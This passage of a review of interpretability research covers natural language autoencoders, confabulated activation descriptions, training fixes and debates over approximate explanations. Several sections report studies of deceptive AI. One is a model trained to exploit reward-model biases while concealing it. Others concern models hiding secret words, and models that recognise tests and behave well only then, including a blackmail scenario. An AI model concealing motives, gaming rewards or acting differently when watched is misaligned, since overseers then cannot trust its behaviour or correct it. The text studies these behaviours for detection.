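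The descriptions often contain invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a specific chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. They therefore recommend reading descriptions for themes and checking any conclusion by another method. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, although the experiment with deleted claims gave some reason to expect it to fall.

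Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three open models and found that the problem worsened as reconstruction improved. They used a language model to split each description into claims and check them against the source text. For four autoencoders that Anthropic released, the text did not support, or contradicted, 76% to 93% of the claims. Because the check uses only the source text, a true claim about what the model was about to write could also count as unsupported.

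The same descriptions were very informative. Another language model, given only the description, picked the real continuation of the text out of ten candidates 97–99% of the time. One example suggests how a description can contain errors and still be informative. The source gave a singer's surname as Grizzell, and the description offered "Gellell" and "Ellzell". These names are wrong, but they look and sound similar to the right one, which may be why they help the reconstructor.

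A claim can also be useless to the reconstructor, whether or not it is true. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, a single-author preprint, changed specific claims one at a time to false alternatives and checked whether the reconstruction got worse. The audit used a released autoencoder for the open model Qwen-2.5-7B. Its descriptions had a reconstruction score of 0.84, which is not an FVE. The score is the cosine similarity between the real and rebuilt activations, rescaled so that 0 is the average for mismatched pairs and 1 is perfect:

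$$\tilde{r} = \frac{\cos(\hat{h}, h) - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}$$

If mismatched pairs had an average similarity of 0.5, for example, a similarity of 0.92 would give a score of 0.84.

Only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims mattered to this score (4.2% with a more lenient threshold and 1.6% with a stricter one). The 2% is a lower bound, because in a control the method recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Even if it detected the specific claims that matter at only that rate, the real share would be about 7.5%.

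The score held up under paraphrasing but fell sharply when Dingeto masked the content words, so it evidently depends on the gist. Much of the detail may not be in the activation, since a probe recovered the gist of a text about three times as accurately as specific facts. The verbalizer still has to produce a fluent description, and it seems to fill the gaps with plausible details.

### Can different training make the descriptions truer?

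One possible fault is the squared error. Lek and colleagues give the example of an activation that always has length 1 and is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The description "horizontal" is useful because it rules out two of the four directions. But right and left average to zero, so the best single guess has an expected squared error of 2 with or without the description, and the verbalizer gets no credit for providing it.

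Their variant, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the text, and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, "horizontal" settles the matter. Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in useful information and reduced the share of unsupported claims:

| Model | Released by Anthropic | Standard method, retrained | Flow-NLA |
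|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | none | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Most claims still had no support in the source text. Lek and colleagues say that richer feedback does not guarantee that the source supports the claims or that they describe the mechanism faithfully. Flow-NLA still rewards any text that helps predict the activation.

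Dingeto shows that a description can be false and still allow good reconstruction of the model's internal state. The synthetic tests used stories and marketplace scenes generated from a template, so the correct description was always known. In all five standard training runs, the verbalizer, which writes the descriptions, and the reconstructor, which rebuilds the internal state from them, developed private codes that relied on false wording. For instance, the verbalizer might write "blue" whenever the story said "red", and the reconstructor might learn to read "blue" as red. Correcting the mistake would then lower the reconstruction score. When Dingeto substituted a reconstructor that had never seen this verbalizer's text, changing the coded words affected the reconstruction in only 8–23% of cases, compared with 53–89% before, while changing true claims mattered as much as it had with the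 original reconstructor.

These systems were small and artificial. Neither Denamganaï nor Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found much sign of such codes in autoencoders for real language models, but the synthetic tests show that the objective allows codes, so they are still worth checking for.

Dingeto proposes training the model under study instead of the verbalizer. In this method, called RECAP, small linear predictors read chosen facts from the activation while the model is learning to predict text. Their errors are added to the model's training loss, so the model learns to keep those facts readable. In the synthetic tests, newly trained verbalizers then stated the chosen facts almost perfectly, and the codes disappeared.

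The improvement was smaller on Pythia-160M, a real but small language model. Of the words the verbalizer listed as being in the text, 44% were there, compared with 6% without RECAP. A probe that read the activation directly did better, scoring a true claim above a false one 96.5% of the time, compared with 82.3% without RECAP. Checking a claim with the probe is therefore safer than trusting the verbalizer's description.

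RECAP covers only facts chosen in advance, and it has to be part of the model's training. It also concerns what an activation contains, not what the model does with it. When Dingeto changed the activation that held the chosen facts, the model's behaviour barely changed.

### Subtracting one activation from another

Stronger evidence that descriptions reflect the activation comes from cases with a known answer. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested whether arithmetic on activations changes the text accordingly, using word analogies such as king − man + woman, which should give "queen". Across four open models, the verbalizer named the right word in 80–87% of descriptions and hardly ever mentioned the subtracted one. A verbalizer that only made plausible guesses about the topic would not leave out the subtracted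 word so consistently. The verbalizer did nearly as well (77–82%) on analogies where descriptions of the third word's activation alone (here "woman") never mentioned the answer.

They then studied models fine-tuned (trained further) to conceal a secret word. They ran the original and the fine-tuned model on the same neutral prompt, subtracted one activation from the other, and had the verbalizer describe the difference. For most of the fine-tuned models, at least some descriptions named the secret word.

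Further training on such differences, with a bonus for naming the right word, raised the share of descriptions that named new secret words from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma-3-12B. The Qwen verbalizer mostly named other models' secret words in less than 2% of descriptions, so it had not simply learned to mention more nouns.

The method did worse when the change was a broad tendency, as in models trained on bad medical advice or risky financial advice. Reports based on its descriptions averaged 2.67 out of 5, compared with 3.55 for the best rival method and 1.80 for questioning the models directly. Blasi Núñez and colleagues noticed that the descriptions usually open with the genre and format of the text and mention the relevant subject only briefly. This pattern probably comes from training.

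Rewarding the right word makes truth part of the objective, but only where researchers already know the answer. Activation oracles also depend on such knowledge, because they are language models trained to answer questions about activations using examples with known answers. A researcher can ask an oracle directly whether, for example, a model suspects it is being tested. Karvonen and colleagues introduced activation oracles under this name in 2025, and the oracles' average grade in the comparison above was 3.18.

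However, the question can suggest the answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles with a simple recipe, rewording a question changed the scores by up to 10% in either direction. In one case, an oracle asked to explain a model's answer to a question about bypassing electronic locks invented a reason about memorable brand names. An unprompted description that mentions Russian is better evidence that the model thinks the user is Russian than a "yes" to a direct question.

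### What the model does not say

Researchers most want descriptions of what a model does not reveal in its answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested such descriptions on a version of Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. During training, a separate "reward model" scores a language model's answers. This version of Haiku was trained on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, and then learned to exploit most of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. For example, it put chocolate in recipes. An AI agent had to find the common cause of such behaviours without access to the training data.

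According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, the agent succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with the autoencoder and in less than 3% without it. Some descriptions named the Oxford study, although the autoencoder's training data never mentioned it. An autoencoder trained on a later layer described individual biases but not their common cause. In other runs, the agent could search the model's training data. The descriptions gave no advantage when it could search only data from the first stage, which included the invented documents, because a search for "reward model" found those documents almost at once. The descriptions did help when it could search data from all stages, apparently because it then looked mainly in the later ones.

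This result shows that the descriptions can be useful, but not that the information came from the activations. The verbalizer started as a copy of the altered Haiku, so it had also learned about the invented study and could have described it from its own weights. One could test this by giving the same verbalizer the activations of an unaltered Haiku. If it still wrote about reward-model biases, the activations would not be the source.

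Descriptions also suggest that suspicion of being tested is more common in models than their outputs show. Anthropic reports signs of such suspicion on 26% of problems in a well-known coding benchmark and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, the signs became rarer or stayed about as common. Adding a direction that represents being tested made the signs more common, and subtracting it made them rarer.

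Some state in the model evidently tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld point out that this state may not be a belief about being tested. A state that responded to artificial prompts or to the format of benchmarks would pass all these checks. A better test would be a multiple-choice homework question pasted in by an ordinary user, because it has the format of a benchmark but nobody is testing the model. The descriptions also missed some clear cases. In a blackmail scenario, the model openly voiced suspicion of a test more often than the descriptions showed it, partly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long answer.

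### Reports by people

People also give fluent but false explanations of their behaviour. Šekrst and Geld cite the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, who argued in 1977 that people often have no direct access to the processes behind their judgments and explain them with general beliefs about how people decide. In a 2005 experiment, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers then sometimes secretly swapped the photographs. Many participants did not notice and gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it carried the one looks like the same kind of mistake, since it seems to have added the numbers in another way.

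People's reports of what they were attending to during a task can be good evidence. The psychologists Ericsson and Simon distinguished such reports from explanations of why someone did something, which require inference. Similarly, "this text is about carrots and rabbits" is a safer description of an activation than "the model is trying to mislead the grader".

A verbalizer is a separate network that receives one stored activation after the fact, so it is not introspecting even in this limited sense. Its style comes from summaries written by a model that never saw any activations. It is more like an observer interpreting a brain scan than a person reporting a thought. The psychologists could also catch false reports because they had recorded which face each participant chose, but there is usually no such record of a model's beliefs and plans.

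Šekrst and Geld therefore propose reporting a description's identification of a state separately from its claims about what the state does, and marking those claims as hypotheses until they are tested. They also want every use of the method to come with its error rate on checkable claims, and stricter tests where a mistake would have serious consequences. They suggest testing a claim about a state's role with little effort by editing the claim in the description, reconstructing the state from the original and edited descriptions, and adding the difference to the model's internal state, as in the rabbit experiment.

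However, this test can't show much by their own argument, since the model may just react to the content of the edit. A better test would be to intervene on the original state, as the Dallas experiment did by suppressing the features for Texas. If an activation makes the model soften bad news, removing it should make the answer blunter without changing the news.

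## When is an approximate explanation good enough?

Most of the concept-level explanations that researchers have tested hold in most cases but not all. Science and engineering often rely on approximations, so this may not matter. Whether it does depends on how someone wants to use the explanation and whether they know where it fails.

### A perfect copy would replace the original

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, rejects approximate explanations for decisions in areas such as criminal justice and healthcare. A common kind of explanation is a simpler model that imitates the original. She argues that a perfect imitation could replace the original, so if people still need the original, the imitation must be wrong somewhere. If the two models agree on 90% of cases, one explanation in ten is wrong, and a judge can't tell whether a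 particular defendant's explanation is one of the wrong ones.

Rudin argues that an explanation can closely match a model's predictions and still be wrong about how the model makes them. Models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again mostly rely on age and criminal history, which correlate with race. A second model could therefore use race to imitate the predictions, even though the original doesn't use it. Rudin suspects that journalists at ProPublica were misled by such a model when they accused COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use, of depending on race.

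Rudin's solution is to use models that people can read from the start. COMPAS needs more than 130 items of information, but according to Rudin, a model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts new arrests equally well. She had never encountered a high-stakes problem that required an unreadable model. But her argument is strongest for tables of meaningful quantities, such as age or number of arrests. Nobody has found a short list of rules that can continue any text, and the weight-sparse transformers that come closest to a readable language model are less capable than ordinary transformers of the same size.

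Rudin's argument about perfect copies also applies only to explanations that could replace the model. For example, the explanation "the model identifies the state before it retrieves the capital" could be completely true, but nobody could use it to answer questions about capitals.

### False but useful

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, replies to Rudin that an explanation can be strictly false and still help people understand. Scientists often use idealisations, or deliberate distortions. For example, biologists explain why vampire bats feed hungry neighbours with regurgitated blood by modelling the behaviour as a two-player game in an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Real bat populations are finite and reproduce sexually, but the false assumptions remove complications and make it easier to see how bats benefit in the long run from returning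 favours.

Fleisher argues that LIME, a widely used explanation method, relies on useful idealisation. LIME makes many small changes to an input, for example by greying out parts of a photograph, and records how the model's answer changes. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The network doesn't compute that sum, but the sum can show which parts of the photograph mattered. Fleisher looks for three signs that a falsehood is a useful idealisation: it simplifies the account, marks what makes no difference, and isolates the pattern of interest. He admits that plain mistakes can also simplify, so the account must predict well too.

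Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, objects that Fleisher shows only what methods like LIME aim for and not whether they achieve it. One test she proposes is to remove the features that an explanation treats as irrelevant. If $b$ is the model's decision, $X$ the full set of features and $Y$ any group of supposedly irrelevant ones, then the decision should stay the same:

$$b(X - Y) = b(X)$$

Sullivan knew of no experiment that had applied this test. But other researchers had built models that hid their most important feature from LIME, which suggests that LIME would not reliably pass it. Fleisher concedes that explanation methods often disagree about which features matter and that successful uses may still be rare. He and Sullivan agree that falsehood alone does not make an explanation bad, so the remaining problem is how to recognise a misleading explanation.

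### Gas laws and feature labels

The ideal gas law relates a gas's pressure $P$, volume $V$ and temperature $T$ to its amount $n$ by $PV = nRT$, where $R$ is a constant. The law treats molecules as if they did not interact, which is false. Physicists can correct for this with a longer equation:

$$\frac{PV}{nRT} = 1 + B\,\frac{n}{V} + C\left(\frac{n}{V}\right)^2 + \dots$$

The numbers $B$ and $C$ depend on the gas and its temperature, and reflect how the molecules interact. For carbon dioxide at room temperature, the first correction is about −0.005 at atmospheric pressure and about −0.05 at ten times that pressure. An engineer who knows the pressure can therefore estimate the law's error before using it, and switch to a better equation if the error is too large. Smolensky had a similar relationship in mind when he compared concept-level descriptions to Newtonian mechanics, which is very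 accurate for everyday objects but not exact.

Sullivan contrasts the gas law with a 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computing time, the modellers assumed that nitrogen from roads spreads only 5 km, but they let nitrogen from farms travel much further. This attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and they later removed the assumption. It might have been harmless for estimating pollution next to a motorway, but it distorted a comparison between roads and farms.

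The feature label "names of fruit" is less accurate than the gas law is at ordinary pressures. The more serious difference is that a reader cannot estimate from a new text how far off the label is, whereas the pressure of a gas indicates how far off the gas law is.

A longer label could read "names of fruit in texts about food; untested on code and poetry". It would be no more accurate for texts about food, but readers would know when not to rely on it.

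Reconstruction error is the closest thing researchers have to a measure of when an explanation is good enough, because they can calculate it for every input. When Haiku refused the scrambled request for malware, researchers could tell from the large errors that their graph could not explain why. Small errors are less informative, since a transcoder can reproduce a network's outputs perfectly and still get the steps wrong. It is also unclear how small an error has to be. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, could not tell what a lower error meant for what the autoencoders could do.

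### Should researchers aim for complete explanations?

The DeepMind team, led by Neel Nanda, now judges its methods by whether they help with concrete tasks. For example, it tested its prediction that a classifier built on a few autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar kinds of data. The classifier generally did not, and the team learned more from such results than from reconstruction errors. The team no longer aims to reverse-engineer whole networks, although it can't rule out that others will succeed.

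Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, think that complete explanations probably won't work. They compare networks to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. They doubt that a paragraph could describe the behaviour of an advanced model that takes up terabytes. If it could, they argue, engineers could probably make the model far smaller.

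This argument resembles Rudin's and has a similar weakness. A telephone directory fills hundreds of pages, but one sentence explains how to look up a number. If much of a model's size comes from stored facts, an explanation of how it retrieves them could also be short. Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about exceptions is harder to answer. A short explanation leaves out the unusual cases that follow no simple rule, and those are often the dangerous ones.

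Some researchers recommend starting from patterns of activity across many units that correspond to traits such as honesty, and amplifying or suppressing those patterns. This avoids tracing every step of the network's computation, but someone still has to show that a pattern labelled "honesty" represents honesty.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) responds to such doubts by arguing that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, because people designed the networks and can study them as closed, deterministic systems. Potts adds that biologists have not given up on understanding living things. This is a good reason to keep trying, but complete access to a network's numbers does not guarantee that a short description of them exists. Ayonrinde and Jaburi only conjecture that one exists, and they concede that their field would be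 intractable otherwise.

Leo Gao, who worked on the weight-sparse transformers, argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that researchers are finding simpler and more rigorously faithful circuits. He also thinks that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on in a model. If he is right, judging every method by its immediate use could lead researchers to abandon work that would have become useful later. Similarly, a commenter on the DeepMind post doubts that Newton or Darwin could have predicted how their theories would change the world.

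A method can also do well on a task for the wrong reason. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls DeepMind's approach "quietly broken" and objects to judging interpretability tools by a chosen downstream metric. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues that both sides get something important right, and that the pragmatists are right to check their ideas against real data and behaviour.

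### Three uses that tolerate errors

People who want to predict a model's ordinary behaviour need an explanation that is usually right, even if it isn't faithful. The model that wrongly used race could still predict most of the original model's decisions, as long as race, age and criminal history stayed correlated in the same way. If it were applied to a group for whom the correlation was different, its predictions would fail without warning. How many errors are acceptable also depends on the stakes. Misreading handwriting now and then does little harm, but *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) warns that a single error in a high-stakes decision may be too many.

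An explanation used to find the cause of a fault only has to provide a good lead. In one of Fleisher's examples, a classifier distinguished wolves from huskies in photographs. LIME showed that it was relying on snow in the background, which the training photographs of wolves happened to contain. An engineer can check this quickly by testing the classifier on a photograph of a husky in snow. When checks are this quick, an explanation that is right one time in ten can still save a lot of work, much as the descriptions of Haiku's activations helped an AI agent find the model's hidden motive more often. Rudin warns that the engineer now has to troubleshoot both the classifier and the model that explains it, which is a drawback when the leads are hard to check.

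Fleisher writes that an explanation of a loan refusal must name what actually caused it, or it fails to respect the applicant's right to an explanation. Similarly, Sullivan thinks an explanation that is probably right may be enough for debugging a model, but that people may want the actual reason rather than the most probable one. An idealised explanation that works well for an engineer could therefore be unacceptable for a loan applicant.

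When the goal is to change a behaviour, researchers can measure success directly. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the measured rate dropped to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Researchers then took a direction in the model's activations that represented being tested and subtracted it, which raised the rate to about 8%. According to a summary of Nanda's (2025) talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, this simple method worked better than more complex ones.

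The DeepMind team considers this a model for useful research, and the edit revealed a problem that the tests had missed. But the edit only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, so the true rate of bad behaviour could be higher than 8%. The rate could also be lower if the edit caused some of that behaviour. Comparing it with edits along random directions of the same size can help to detect such damage.

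Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a feature can remain useful for controlling a model even if the account of its role is wrong. They also cite a 2026 benchmark in which researchers tried to make a Llama model answer in a chosen language. A simpler method, which used a direction calculated from the model's activations and needed no list of labelled features, scored 84.5, compared with 42.3 for a direction built from autoencoder features. The two directions were applied at different layers, so the autoencoder features may not be the cause of the gap.

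### Ruling a behaviour out

Far fewer errors are acceptable when someone wants to show that a model will never do something. Suppose an explanation implies that a model never helps users to make a weapon, and its predictions fail on 0.1% of inputs, or 10 in every 10,000. Any case in which the model does help would be one of these failures, so the model could help with a weapon on as many as 10 in every 10,000 inputs. Even one case in 10,000 would mean a thousand cases a day for a model that receives ten million requests a day.

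A more accurate explanation does not easily solve the problem, because confirming that it fails on fewer than one in 10,000 inputs would take about 30,000 random tests without a failure. If the model had helped with a weapon in any of those tests, the testers would have seen it without an explanation. An explanation checked only on random inputs therefore gives no stronger guarantee than watching the model on the same inputs. Random tests are also a poor guide to what happens when users deliberately search for inputs on which the model misbehaves.

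A proof could cover inputs that nobody has tested, but the small errors that defeated Gross and colleagues' proofs would be much harder to control in a large model. Nanda told Robert Wiblin in a 2025 interview that he saw no realistic way to understand models well enough to give the robust guarantees some people want, and Wiblin reports that Nanda now considers the most ambitious vision of interpretability probably dead. In the near term, Potts would rely mainly on large teams trying to provoke bad behaviour, while investing in interpretability for when such tests no longer suffice. The Alignment Research Center is more hopeful. In *Returning to ARC*, its executive director describes plans to find mechanistic explanations of networks and use them to detect misalignment, and calls this an ambitious bet.

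An approximate explanation could help to rule out a behaviour if people knew where the explanation failed. If a reliable warning identified the 10 inputs in 10,000 on which the explanation fails, people could check those inputs or have the model refuse to answer them, without having to explain them. But the warning would have to catch nearly all such inputs, and people cannot rely on reconstruction error to do that.
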